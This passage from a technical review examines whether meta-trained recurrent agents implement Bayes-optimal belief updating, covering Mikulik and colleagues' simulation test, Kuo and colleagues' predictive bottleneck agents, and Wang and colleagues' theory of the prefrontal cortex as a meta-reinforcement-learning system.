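
Mikulik and colleagues describe the second direction as "most likely a failure of injectivity". A function is injective if it never sends two different states to the same one. They think the network probably remembers more than it needs to. For example, if a network uses different states for HTH and THH, the map from network to ideal agent merges them, and no function can map the merged state back to both.

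If the equations held exactly, this would be the only possible explanation for networks that predict ideally. But the measured version of the test discards most of the network's components, which can make the output wrong even when there is no surplus memory. Suppose a belief consists of one number b, spread evenly around zero, and the network stores it as the point (b, b²/10). There is one network state for each belief, so nothing is surplus. The first principal component is b, so it maps perfectly to the belief and back. But implanting a belief sets the second component to its average, so the output will be wrong if it depends on that component.

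The state dissimilarities suggest that something like this happened, at least on the bandits. Surplus memory in the retained components would make them hard to predict from the ideal belief, as in the one-unit network, which scored 0.38. After training, the scores from ideal to network were between 0.003 and 0.095. On the bandit with normal rewards and a wide prior, the map explained about 98% of the variance in the network's four main components, but with the implanted states the network played no better than an untrained one. The cause is probably in the other 508 components, although the output could also be unusually sensitive to small errors in the first four.

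Those 508 components might contain surplus details about the order of events, or part of the belief itself. One could measure the effect of discarding them by taking the network's own state, replacing all but the first four components with their averages, and putting it back. This test doesn't involve a map, so any change in the output would be due to the missing components. Surplus memory is easier to test directly, by giving the network HTH and THH and comparing the full states.

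Some independent support for surplus memory comes from Kuo and colleagues, who later ran the comparison on a wider range of tasks. They found that state dissimilarity in the ideal-to-network direction stayed high in recurrent layers even after training.

Whatever the cause, the low state dissimilarities are evidence for something like a belief. For the uniform coin, the score from ideal to network fell from 0.209 to 0.015 with training, so by the end the counts almost completely determined the network's two main components. A network that only kept a trace of its inputs would not pass this part of the test. The evidence from the bandits is weaker, because their scores were already between 0.051 and 0.181 before training and one of them then rose.

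### How powerful should the map be?

One NeurIPS reviewer of Mikulik and colleagues' paper could not tell whether the structural results came from the trained agents or from the map, which is a network with three hidden layers. For the bandit tasks, each layer has 256 units, giving the map about 134,000 adjustable weights to relate four numbers to four others. The map is scored on new episodes, so it can't succeed by memorising its training data, but it can still do calculations that the agent doesn't do.

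In a related method, *causal abstraction*, a network counts as implementing an algorithm if some map links their internal states so that altering the network's state has the same effect as altering the algorithm's. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched with any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activity, which also makes the reservoir effect possible.

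They also found this in practice. With flexible maps, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for finding the person who is the indirect object of a sentence in 100% of tests. The smallest trained models could also be matched with the algorithm, even though they could not do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, which suggests that the complexity of the map might be a better measure than its success.

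This problem mostly affects the map from network to ideal agent. On the bandit tasks, the state dissimilarity in that direction was 0.028–0.119 before training and 0.023–0.099 afterwards, so it is almost no evidence of what the networks learned. On the coin tasks, it fell from 0.34–0.45 to about 0.03 or less. The map received only two components of the coin networks' states, too few to reconstruct the counts from the trace of past inputs in an untrained network.

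In the other direction, a function can't send one count to several states, however flexible it is. But flexibility could hide this failure if researchers trained the map on outputs instead of states. In the coin example, the map could send (1, 1) to HT every time, and the history machine would give the right prediction, 1/2, even when the tosses had come in the order TH. The outputs would match perfectly, and only a comparison of the states would show the surplus memory. A low output dissimilarity is therefore convincing only together with a low state dissimilarity.

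Restricting the map to linear functions would limit what it can add, but could also miss real structure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others consider them too restrictive. It also cites small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in a clearly nonlinear code, which a linear test would have missed.

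The reviewer suggested another control, an agent that remembers only its last few observations. No map could recover the counts of a long episode from such an agent, so if it scored well, the test would have to be flawed. Mikulik and colleagues' paper includes agents with limited memory, but it compares only their performance, not their states. The reviewer was satisfied with the reply and raised the paper's rating.

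### Episodes the test never covers

The exact definition of simulation applies to every trace, and 20 pulls of a two-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1 have about a trillion possible sequences of choices and rewards. Mikulik and colleagues tested each pair of agents on 500 episodes.

In the bandit tasks, the fully trained network generated all the inputs, including those for testing earlier versions of itself. Since it soon settles on the better arm, the test rarely covers long runs on the worse one. Another NeurIPS reviewer of Mikulik and colleagues' paper asked whether the results would differ if the ideal agent generated the inputs instead. A test with random choices would be more demanding still, because it would include histories that neither agent normally produces. Mikulik and colleagues say the main obstacle to using their method on more complex agents is the need for episodes that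 cover enough of an agent's possible experience.

A third reviewer thought the paper played down the failed direction, and suggested that the networks might have picked up accidental patterns in their training data. Two agents that differ only in surplus memory behave alike on the training tasks, but may behave differently on new ones. If a network represents HTH and THH differently, a change in the task could lead it to make different predictions after the two sequences. This cannot happen in the count machine, which has the same state for both.

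The comparison also requires a known ideal agent. For the bandits, the doubts about Gittins indices affect only the output measure, since the counts are the right belief whichever policy uses them. For most tasks of practical interest, though, nobody can calculate the ideal belief. The meta-review of Mikulik and colleagues' paper recommended acceptance but was sceptical on this point, because tasks with exact solutions "seem fundamentally different from problems of real significance". The method can also compare two trained agents, and Mikulik and colleagues hope to use it to sort agents into classes, so that findings about one agent would apply to the rest of its class. Such a comparison could show that two agents work alike, but not that either is close to optimal.

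### What "implement" means

The title *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* is defensible if "implement" has its computer-science meaning. In Lynch and Vaandrager's account, an implementation typically contains more detail than its specification, and a simulation shows that the specification allows everything the implementation does. This requires a map from the network to the ideal agent, and the mapping worked in that direction. But the history machine also implements the count machine in this sense, so the experiments don't support reading the title as a claim that the networks work by updating compact beliefs.

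In the abstract, Mikulik and colleagues say only that one agent can approximately simulate the other, but in the conclusion they write that they have confirmed the theoretical claim that fully trained meta-learners and Bayes-optimal agents are "computationally equivalent". Their definition of equivalence requires simulation in both directions, and simulation in the second direction failed on most of the bandits and only partly succeeded on several prediction tasks.

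Mikulik and colleagues also softened one claim between versions of their paper. The abstract on the conference website calls memory-based meta-learning "a general technique" for approximating Bayes-optimal agents, even on tasks that nobody can currently solve exactly. A reviewer objected that two-armed bandits and 100 million training steps don't support this, and in the paper itself the sentence reads "might serve as a general technique".

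## Training agents to hold compact beliefs

Surplus memory does not hurt an agent's performance on its training tasks, but it could change the agent's choices on unfamiliar ones. Anyone who wants to read the agent's belief also has to separate it from the rest of the hidden state. Kuo and colleagues argue that surplus memory limits both interpretability and generalisation. They trained an agent's memory on prediction instead of reward, and used Mikulik and colleagues' state-machine comparison to test whether its states came closer to the ideal belief than those of RL².

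### Learning what to remember by predicting

The forerunner of this design is VariBAD, which Zintgraf and colleagues introduced in 2019. In RL², reward alone has to teach the network both what to remember and what to do. VariBAD divides the work among three networks:

1. A recurrent *encoder* reads the observations, actions and rewards so far. It puts out a probability distribution over a short vector, m, which stands for the unknown task.
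2. A *decoder* takes a sample of m and predicts the observations and rewards of the whole run, past and future. The agent needs it only during training.
3. A *policy* reads the current observation and the distribution over m, and chooses the action.

Without the decoder and its loss, VariBAD is essentially RL². The decoder also makes the belief easy to inspect. When the agent searched a grid for a hidden goal, the decoder's predicted chance of reward fell to zero in each cell it had visited. Once the agent found the goal, the variance of m dropped almost to zero. On simulated running robots, VariBAD and RL² were the only methods tested that adapted within a single episode, but RL² learned more slowly and less stably.

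In Kuo and colleagues' version, an encoder of 256 recurrent units feeds a *bottleneck* of 4 to 16 units, which holds the means and variances of m. Two small decoders use m and the agent's next action to predict the next observation and the next reward. At every step, training increases

E_m [ log p(oₜ₊₁ | m, aₜ) + log p(rₜ₊₁ | m, aₜ) ] − 0.01 × KL[ qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁ ]

where o is the observation, r is the reward, a is the action and qₜ is the distribution over m at step t. The first part is highest when the predictions are accurate. The second part is a penalty for changing the distribution. For example, moving a mean by one standard deviation costs half a nat before the 0.01 weighting. Changes that don't improve the predictions lower the total, which should discourage the encoder from separating histories that have the same future. This objective is a version of the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO),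 a standard choice for networks that infer hidden variables.

The policy is a small feedforward network that takes the bottleneck as input. Reward trains the policy but not the encoder, which Zintgraf and colleagues had also found to work well. For comparison, Kuo and colleagues gave RL² the same layers, including the bottleneck, but no decoders, and trained the whole network on reward.

In theory, a bottleneck trained to predict only one step ahead could omit information that an agent needs to explore well. In a two-armed bandit, the decoders need only the two current reward probabilities, so the bottleneck would not have to record how much evidence supports each one. VariBAD is less exposed to this problem because it scores the same m against the whole run. In practice, a map from Kuo and colleagues' bottleneck recovered the full set of counts with a state dissimilarity of 0.018, so the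 bottleneck held more than the decoders required.

### Tigers, carts and changing bandits

Mikulik and colleagues had compared agents only on bandits that stay the same throughout an episode. Kuo and colleagues used ten tasks, including five in which the hidden facts change during the episode. In their changing bandits, each arm switches at random between two reward probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.1. In a continuous task, the agent drives a cart along a line towards a hidden goal at one end or the other, and its only clue is a noisy measure of distance.

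The *Tiger problem* is a classic test of when to stop gathering information. One door hides a tiger (−100) and the other a treasure (+10). The agent can open a door or listen for a clue about where the tiger is (−1). Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure that the treasure is behind it. If clues are correct 80% of the time, two clues that agree bring the probability to 94%. If they are correct 70% of the time, two bring it to only 84%, so the agent needs a third, which brings it to 93%. Clues for opposite doors cancel out, so the ideal belief is a single number that doesn't depend on the order of the clues. Kuo and colleagues used both levels of accuracy, and added a version in which the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step, so that recent clues count for more than old ones.

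### Similar returns, different states

Both agents came close to the ideal return on eight of the ten tasks. On the other two, the moving tiger with 70% accuracy and an eleven-armed bandit, only the predictive agent came close.

The table shows the state dissimilarity from ideal agent to network for nine of the tasks. This is the direction in which surplus memory causes errors. Lower values mean that the ideal belief more fully determines the network's state.

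| Task | RL², bottleneck | Predictive, bottleneck | RL², recurrent layer | Predictive, recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanging bandit | 0.054 | 0.008 | 0.114 | 0.214 |
| Changing bandit, identical arms | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.103 | 0.049 |
| Changing bandit, different rewards | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.105 | 0.049 |
| Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.250 | 0.283 |
| Tiger, 70% accuracy | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.182 | 0.366 |
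| Moving tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.063 | 0.018 | 0.295 | 0.144 |
| Moving tiger, 70% accuracy | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.354 | 0.207 |
| Eleven-armed oracle bandit | 0.513 | 0.023 | 0.537 | 0.393 |
| Cart | 0.305 | 0.132 | 0.360 | 0.328 |

The predictive agent's bottleneck scored lower on every task. In the other direction, from network to ideal agent, the state dissimilarities were small for both agents, and on several tasks they were lower for RL². RL² had therefore usually kept the belief, along with other information.

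The size of the gap is uncertain. Mikulik and colleagues rescaled the states so that every component had the same variance, but Kuo and colleagues' appendix describes a plain mean squared error and mentions no rescaling. Without rescaling, a layer whose activity covers a narrower range gets a lower score for that reason alone.

The output dissimilarities do not have this problem, and they show a smaller difference. On the changing bandits, both agents played about equally well from bottleneck states that a map predicted from the ideal belief. Anything extra in RL²'s bottleneck made little difference to its choices on that task.

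### The bottleneck is not the memory

The recurrent layers remained far from minimal in both agents. On the unchanging bandit and the two tasks with a stationary tiger, the predictive agent's recurrent layer was further from the ideal belief than RL²'s.

At each step, the encoder computes the bottleneck afresh from the recurrent layer, which carries the memory forward. The agent could therefore keep a full record of events in the recurrent layer and work out the belief from it each time, as the history machine does. Researchers can read a compact belief from Kuo and colleagues' agent, and the agent's policy acts on that belief, but it remains unproven whether the agent computes by updating a compact belief.

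Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, measured how much memory a readout can miss. Their networks learned to imitate an expert on a task that requires two bits of memory. A discrete code read from an ordinary recurrent network contained only 1.06 bits, because the hidden state carried the rest. In their own design, the code is the only memory, and each new code depends only on the previous code, the last action and the new observation. A comparison with the ideal agent would be more conclusive for an agent built this way.

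### Paying for information and wasting it

The *oracle bandit* is Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit with six pulls instead of five. One arm again gives a reward of 5 and nine give 1. The eleventh, the oracle, gives a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 gives 5.

| Strategy | Average total reward, undiscounted |
|---|---|
| Pull the oracle, then the arm it indicates | 25.55 |
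| Skip the oracle and try arms until one pays 5 | 14.40 |
| Pull the oracle, ignore the answer, then search | 11.55 |

The predictive agent learned the best strategy. RL² learned to pull the oracle first but did not use the answer consistently. Over the last five pulls, using the answer earns 14 more reward than searching, so starting with the oracle increases the average total reward once a player uses the answer in slightly more than one game in five. An agent can therefore learn to pull the oracle long before it learns to use the answer reliably.

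Kuo and colleagues blame inadequate representation. Their measurements suggest more specifically that RL² encoded the ideal belief in its recurrent layer but lost accuracy between that layer and its bottleneck. A map from the recurrent layer recovered the ideal belief with an error of 0.005, compared with 0.065 from the bottleneck. The error from the predictive agent's bottleneck was about 0.001.

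Prediction gives a more specific training signal than reward on this task. After the oracle returns 0.3, arm 3 should return 5 and arm 7 should return 1, so pulling either arm tests whether the encoder has encoded that arm 3 is the better one. Reward training only makes the agent more or less likely to choose the same arm again.

Wang and colleagues, however, had already trained an LSTM on reward to solve this kind of problem. They made the problem easier by giving the network a separate input for each possible reward. Kuo and colleagues' networks received the reward as a single number, and had to tell 0.3 from 0.4 and connect each value with a different arm. RL² may therefore have failed because of this input format, and perhaps because it used a plain recurrent network instead of an LSTM.

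The training algorithm may matter too. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained recurrent agents to steer a hidden counter. In one task, the agent chose about half of the digits of a binary number, the rest were random, and the agent received a reward at the end only if the number was divisible by three. Agents trained with A2C, the algorithm that Kuo and colleagues used, earned 51% of the best possible reward, about the same as random play (48%), and a linear decoder could barely recover the counter's state from their activity. Agents trained with a stronger algorithm, PPO, earned 96%, and the decoder beat a constant guess by 34 percentage points. With five times as much training, A2C agents came close to these results. But the extra training did not help A2C agents on a task that required tracking whether the number of 1s was odd or even.

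### Which part of the design matters

In one of two changes to the predictive agent, Kuo and colleagues let reward train the encoder alongside prediction. On most tasks the bottleneck stayed about as close to the ideal belief as before. On the unchanging bandit, for example, the state dissimilarity from ideal agent to network was 0.007 instead of 0.008. The predictive loss is therefore the most likely reason the belief is compact. Keeping reward from training the encoder doesn't explain it, and neither does a narrow layer alone, since RL² had one of the same size.

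The other change, removing the KL penalty, had mixed effects. On the oracle bandit, the output dissimilarity from ideal agent to network rose from 0.03 to 0.59. On the cart task, the state dissimilarity from ideal agent to network fell from 0.13 to 0.03, and it also fell on two of the changing bandits. The penalty seems to help on some tasks, but it does not reliably make states more compact.

### Do compact beliefs generalise better?

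Kuo and colleagues also trained both agents on the moving tiger with 70% accurate clues, then froze their weights and tested them with 80% accurate clues. The predictive agent's average return was −15.9 and RL²'s was −25.6. In a second experiment, they first trained both agents on oracle bandits whose winning arm was always among the first five. When training continued with the winning arm among the other five, the predictive agent adapted much faster than RL².

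The paper concludes that better representations can improve generalisation, but RL² had performed worse than the predictive agent on both tasks before any transfer. Its poor results afterwards may reflect the same weakness. A fairer test would start from any of the eight tasks on which the two agents did equally well.

The tiger scores are also weak evidence about beliefs. The episodes last 30 to 40 steps, and Kuo and colleagues discount rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step. If the reported scores are discounted, an agent that listened at every step and never opened a door would score between −15.7 and −17.4. The predictive agent's −15.9 falls within that range, and an agent can keep listening without holding any belief. RL² could score −25.6 only by sometimes opening the tiger's door. The difference between the agents might come from how cautious they were.

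Even a fair comparison of these two agents could not isolate the effect of compactness, because the agents also learned from different signals. Predicting observations might teach the encoder useful things about a task whether or not it removes surplus memory. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing predictive agents that differ only in how much surplus memory they keep. Kuo and colleagues' modified agents might have allowed this comparison, but the transfer results cover only RL² and the full predictive agent.

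There is also a theoretical reason to expect limited benefits. The correct update for 70% accurate clues is wrong for 80% accurate ones, so a belief that is ideal for one task will be miscalibrated on the other. Zintgraf and colleagues warned that VariBAD's beliefs would be miscalibrated in this way outside its training distribution, and that its policy might also be unable to interpret these unfamiliar beliefs.

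No direct replication of Kuo and colleagues' comparison seems to have appeared by early December 2026. One of Allchin's experiments comes closest to the fair test, although each of his agents learned a single task. The agents had to track a counter that kept the remainder after division by five. At each step they also saw a symbol that revealed the counter's state 10% of the time and was otherwise noise. On sequences of the lengths used in training, agents trained with a loss for predicting this symbol earned 93% of the best possible reward, and agents trained without it earned 90%. On much longer sequences, the shares were 80% and 61%. The counter's state was also easier to decode in the agents that made predictions. These results support a link between predictive training and generalisation, but they don't show that compactness is responsible. In another version of the task, the extra symbol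 was always noise, so predicting it could teach the agent nothing about the counter.

On larger benchmarks, explicit inference about the task has no clear advantage. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021) found that, in most of its environments, well-tuned recurrent agents trained on reward did at least as well as the specialised methods it tested, which included VariBAD. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (2023) calls this evidence contentious, partly because the recurrent agents had more computation. But it also favours a simple design trained end to end, in which a recurrent network generates the policy's weights, over methods that infer the task explicitly. According to *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025), problems with the ELBO often prevent agents from learning distinct representations of different tasks.

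### When a belief is more than the agent needs

The full belief may be larger than necessary. Li and colleagues describe a robot that sees one cue for which side to grasp an object from and another for which slot to put it in, then has to wait before acting. If each cue has two equally likely values, the robot needs two bits of memory while it waits, one bit after it grasps the object and none after it places it. If the slot cue will reappear before the robot has to place the object, the robot does not need to remember it.

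In another of their tasks, an object had one of up to 512 hidden masses. The mass affected how the robot's arm moved but never which action the expert chose, so the robot didn't need to remember it during the grasp. Networks trained to imitate the expert stored at most 0.1 bits about the mass during the grasp. When Li and colleagues also trained the memory to identify the mass, it stored up to 8.7 bits. Training an agent to predict its observations would similarly encourage it to store the mass, since the mass changes what it observes.

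Li and colleagues also found that training agents to predict the expert's future behaviour makes it easier for them to learn what to remember. In the longest task with image inputs, none of eight training runs stored enough information to reproduce the expert's behaviour. With an added loss for this prediction, six of eight did, and the success rate rose from 8% to 57%. The added loss could also make agents store more than they needed, so Li and colleagues gradually reduced its weight during training, which let the imitation objective and a penalty on memory use remove some of the excess.

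## The prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement-learning system

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed that the brain contains a system similar to the artificial agents described so far. In their theory, the chemical messenger dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain. The trained cortex can then learn a new task through changes in its activity, as an RL² agent does when its weights are frozen.

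### Two systems that seem to do the same job

Dopamine neurons fire more when things turn out better than expected and less when they turn out worse. Neuroscientists usually interpret this signal as a *reward prediction error*. If Vₜ is the future reward expected at step t, the error is

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

A surprising reward makes δ positive, and so does a cue that raises the expected reward. In the standard account, dopamine then changes connections in the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, making the animal more likely to repeat what it did just before the surprise. This is *model-free* learning, which assigns values to actions without using knowledge of how the task works.

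Two groups of findings fit this account poorly. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex encode the values of actions, along with the animal's recent choices and rewards, which is nearly everything a learning algorithm needs to track. The brain therefore seems to have two complete systems for learning from reward. Some researchers suggested that dopamine handles model-free learning while the prefrontal cortex handles *model-based* learning, which predicts what each action will lead to. But dopamine signals also reflect the structure of the task, which a purely model-free system would not represent.

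Wang and colleagues start from three premises, all of which other researchers had already proposed:

1. The prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network together with the parts of the striatum and thalamus that it connects to. The network receives information about recent actions and rewards, chooses actions and estimates V.
2. Dopamine carries a reward prediction error, which adjusts the network's connections by model-free reinforcement learning.
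3. The animal faces a series of related tasks, not a single one.

These are the components of RL². If all three premises hold, a second learning algorithm should emerge in the prefrontal network's activity, suited to the tasks the animal usually encounters. The brain would then have two learning systems because the first produces the second. Dopamine would reflect the structure of the task because the value estimate, V, in its error signal comes from the prefrontal network, which has learned that structure.

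In Wang and colleagues' simulations, slow learning teaches the network the rules of a family of tasks, and fast learning only keeps track of the current task. In a summary for DeepMind's website, however, they suggest that the prefrontal cortex does not rely on slow synaptic changes to learn rules.

The researchers supported the theory by simulating six published experiments. Four of the simulations used a network of 48 LSTM units, and in all six the researchers froze the weights before testing. They looked for robust qualitative effects and did not tune the networks to fit the animals' data, so the resemblances can't be a result of fitting. But this kind of comparison can't establish that the theory explains the data better than its rivals do.

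### Choice history and learning rates

In the first experiment, monkeys looked at one of two targets to get juice. The longer a monkey neglected a target, the more likely it was to pay out:

p = 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹

Here p₀ is the target's base probability and n is the number of trials since the monkey last chose it. If p₀ is 0.1, the chance of reward is 10% when the monkey has just chosen the target and 69% after ten trials without choosing it. Choosing each target in proportion to the rewards it yields is close to the best strategy, and the monkeys did roughly this. Neurons in the upper outer part of their prefrontal cortex encoded the previous choice, the previous reward and the current values of the targets.

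The simulated network also matched its choices to the rewards, even for base probabilities absent from its training. Its units encoded the same variables as the monkeys' neurons. This encoding is weak evidence of a learned algorithm, because the last action and the last reward are inputs to the network. Even random connections would produce units that correlate with them, just as decoders can recover beliefs from untrained networks. The matching behaviour is better evidence, because a network with frozen weights can adapt to new probabilities only by using its memory of past outcomes.

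The second experiment was the bandit with stable and volatile periods. In a stable period, each arm's reward probability stayed at 0.25 or 0.75 for 100 trials. In a volatile one, it switched between 0.2 and 0.8 every 25 trials. To describe how quickly a player adapts, researchers fit a simple rule to its choices:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α sets how far each outcome moves the estimated value V. Closing half the gap between an old estimate and a new average takes two trials with α = 0.3 and about seven with α = 0.1. People use a higher learning rate in volatile periods, as they should, and the dorsal cingulate cortex tracks the volatility.

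The network's learning rate also rose in volatile periods, and 37% of its units tracked the volatility. Wang and colleagues point out that these learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the rate of 0.00005 used to train the weights. The two rates aren't really comparable, since the training rate scales small changes to thousands of weights, while the network's learning rate determines how far a single estimate moves. The frozen weights are more convincing evidence that the fast learning didn't come from weight changes.

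The training setup made this fairly easy to learn. In volatile training periods, each arm paid out either always or never, so one surprising outcome was enough to reveal a switch. The researchers report similar results after removing this link between volatility and predictability.

### Prediction errors that reflect inferred value

The third simulation addresses the puzzle about dopamine most directly. It used the reversal task from the earlier plots, where the hidden states formed two clusters. In this task, only one of two targets brings a reward, and the rewarded side sometimes switches.

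Suppose the left target currently brings a reward of 1, and ignore discounting and later trials. Before a target appears, the expected reward is 0.5. The left target raises it to 1, giving a prediction error of +0.5, and the right target lowers it to 0, giving −0.5. Then the rewarded side switches, and the monkey finds out when the left target brings nothing. If the right target appears next, a learner with a separate value for each target still expects nothing, so the error is negative again, but a learner that knows the rule expects a reward, so the error is +0.5.

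Dopamine neurons in two monkeys followed the second pattern, changing their response to a target before the monkey had experienced its new value. The network reproduced this effect because its estimate of V depends on a hidden state that already reflects the reversal. However, the neurons' response was smaller for an inferred change in value than for an experienced one, and the network did not reproduce this difference. Recordings from the lateral habenula, a region that helps to control dopamine neurons, resembled the network more closely.

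The result shows that reward-based training can produce these signals, but other theories can also explain them. Any brain area that infers the hidden state could pass its estimate to the dopamine system, however it learned to make that inference. For example, *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* accounts for dopamine responses in mice with a model that computes prediction errors from belief states. The model does not assume that dopamine trained the circuit that forms those beliefs.

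### The two-step task

Neuroscientists use the *two-step task* to tell model-based from model-free behaviour. In the version Wang and colleagues simulated, the player first chooses action A or action B. Action A leads to state *a* on 80% of trials and to state *b* on the rest, and action B does the reverse. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. On each trial, there is a 2.5% chance that the two states swap reward probabilities.

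Trials with a rare transition distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose the player chooses A, lands unexpectedly in *b* and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A led to a reward. A model-based learner credits state *b* with the reward and switches to B, which usually leads there.

Rats and people often show the model-based pattern, and so did the frozen network. Its prediction errors also reflected model-based values. In a regression, the errors of a model-based planner explained 89% of their variance, while the part of a model-free learner's errors that did not overlap with the planner's explained less than a millionth. Wang and colleagues conclude that model-free training by dopamine might give rise to model-based learning in the prefrontal cortex.

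The network was more purely model-based than people are. In the original human study, both behaviour and the brain's prediction errors showed a mixture of model-based and model-free learning. A theory in which one system trains the other has to explain why the model-free component persists in people, and the meta-reinforcement-learning paper leaves this question open.

### Other ways to look model-based

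Three years earlier, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) had shown in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that a player can produce the model-based pattern without planning. Their task was much like the one above, but with reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that swapped every 50 trials.

The usual analysis, which looks at how often a player repeats its last choice, can already mislead in this version. A common transition with a reward is four times as likely after a correct first choice as after an incorrect one (64% against 16%), and so is a rare transition without a reward (16% against 4%). A model-free player chooses correctly more often when it already has a strong preference, so these two combinations are more common on trials where it was likely to repeat its choice anyway. This makes the player look sensitive to the transitions. Akam and colleagues confirmed that adding a term for repeating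 correct choices to the analysis removes this artefact.

Two other strategies are harder to rule out. A *reward-as-cue* player treats the last outcome as a signal for what to do next: after a reward in *a* or a failure in *b*, choose A, and otherwise choose B. This is a fixed habit, and it needs no memory beyond the last trial. A *latent-state* player keeps the probability p that *a* is currently the better state and chooses A or B accordingly. After a reward in *a*, it updates this probability by Bayes' rule:

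p′ = 0.8p / [0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)]

It then moves p′ slightly towards one half, because the better state may have changed. This is the ideal belief update described in the earlier sections, much like the one for the tiger that changes doors.

| Strategy | What it carries from one trial to the next | Trials rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | a value for each first action | 59.4% |
| Reward-as-cue | the last outcome and where it occurred | about 60% |
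| Latent-state | the probability that *a* is the better state | about the same as model-based |
| Model-based | a value for each second state | 64.9% |

(The reward-as-cue figure follows from the task's probabilities. A player that always knew the better state would get a reward on 68% of trials.)

A latent-state player only needs to have learned that A is the right choice when *a* is the better state. It never predicts where an action will lead, so Akam and colleagues don't count it as model-based, although they describe its hidden state as a kind of model of the world. They thought such strategies would develop mainly after long practice, which trained animals get but most human participants don't. Simulated networks get more practice than either, with the 2018 network training on a million trials.

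The r² of 0.89 doesn't show which strategy the network learned. The "model-based" planner in that comparison tracked a hidden variable, which of the two second-stage states was better, and updated its belief about it after every outcome. It did not learn a separate value for each state. A latent-state agent with the same belief would expect nearly the same rewards and so produce nearly the same prediction errors.

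Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained networks on the task and fitted all four kinds of strategy to the networks' choices. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best, but only the latent-state model predicted choice probabilities that agreed with the network's from trial to trial. Further training brought the networks closer to this model. In the networks' activity, trials formed groups according to the second state and the reward. Within each group, trials lay along a curve, and their positions on it roughly matched the probability of choosing each action.

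This weakens the claim that model-free training produces planning, at least on this task, but strengthens the case that it produces belief updating, because an agent that infers the latent state needs only a belief about that state and a fixed habit for acting on that belief.

To separate the two, Akam and colleagues suggest a harder version of the task that occasionally reverses the transitions, so that A usually leads to *b*. A planner only has to learn the new transitions, while a latent-state player has to track two hidden facts and choose an action based on their combination. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses a version in which a cue announces these reversals. A recurrent network could still learn a fixed response to each of the four combinations, so even this version would make the latent-state strategy harder to learn but would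 not rule it out.

### Learning to learn with new objects

The two-step task repeatedly presents the network with the same two situations. Harlow's experiment is a better test of learning something new because the monkeys kept seeing new objects. Each pair appeared for six trials, and the objects swapped sides at random, so a monkey had to learn which object hid the food regardless of its position, which took well-practised monkeys only one trial.

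Wang and colleagues replaced the objects with photographs on a simulated screen. The agent had 256 LSTM units and a standard image-processing network, and it received only the pixels and its last action and reward. It had to turn its gaze to a cross in the middle of the screen, then to one of two photographs. One photograph gave a reward of 1 throughout the episode and the other gave −1. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the agent on 1,000 photographs it had never seen. The agent guessed on the first trial and was nearly always right from the second onward.

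Only 14 of the 50 networks reached this level, and the published learning curves are averages over those 14. A mechanism that every healthy monkey relies on would presumably have to be more dependable. The training was also long. Harlow's monkeys needed about 300 pairs of objects, whereas the successful networks, which trained on 32 parallel copies of the task, took a median of 3,413 episodes to learn to see and steer and another 4,875 to reach top performance. The 4,875 episodes matter more for this comparison, because monkeys start such an experiment with working eyes and years of experience.

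The task also provides little evidence about whether networks represent graded beliefs. After one trial, an ideal observer knows for certain which object brings the reward, so a network can succeed by storing that one fact.

### Dopamine as a message

In the first five simulations, the network received the reward as an input. A brain could get this information from the taste of juice, for example, but Wang and colleagues suggest that dopamine itself might carry it. Dopamine would then both slowly change the prefrontal network's connections and immediately signal to the network how the last action turned out. When they replaced the reward input with the prediction error, the network behaved much as before.

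This version gives a new interpretation of experiments that switch dopamine neurons on or off, often with light (optogenetics). In the sixth experiment, rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a large reward. Suppressing dopamine when a lever gave a reward made the rats choose that lever less. Triggering dopamine when the risky lever gave no reward made them choose it more. The usual explanation is that the false error signal changed the rats' synapses.

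In the simulation, the safe lever always gave a reward of 1, and the risky lever gave 4 with probability 0.5 or 0.125, an average of 2 or 0.5 per pull. The agent had two LSTMs, one that estimated V and received the last reward, and another that chose the actions and received the prediction error. Both also received the current observation and the last action. To imitate the interventions, the researchers subtracted 4 from the error after a risky win, subtracted 1 after a safe reward, or added 1 after a risky loss. The agent's preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats', even though its weights were fixed.

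The simulation shows that dopamine could affect choices through activity alone, but the rats' behaviour also fits the synaptic explanation. The two explanations differ in when an effect should appear and how long it should last. The simulation did not test these differences.

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, built a rival model that makes a different prediction for the two-step task. A recurrent network representing the prefrontal cortex learns to predict the next observation. A separate feedforward network representing the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, learns values and actions from reward. Kuo and colleagues' predictive agent divides these functions in nearly the same way. The recurrent network learned to track which second state was better, because it could not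 predict the outcomes of later trials without that information.

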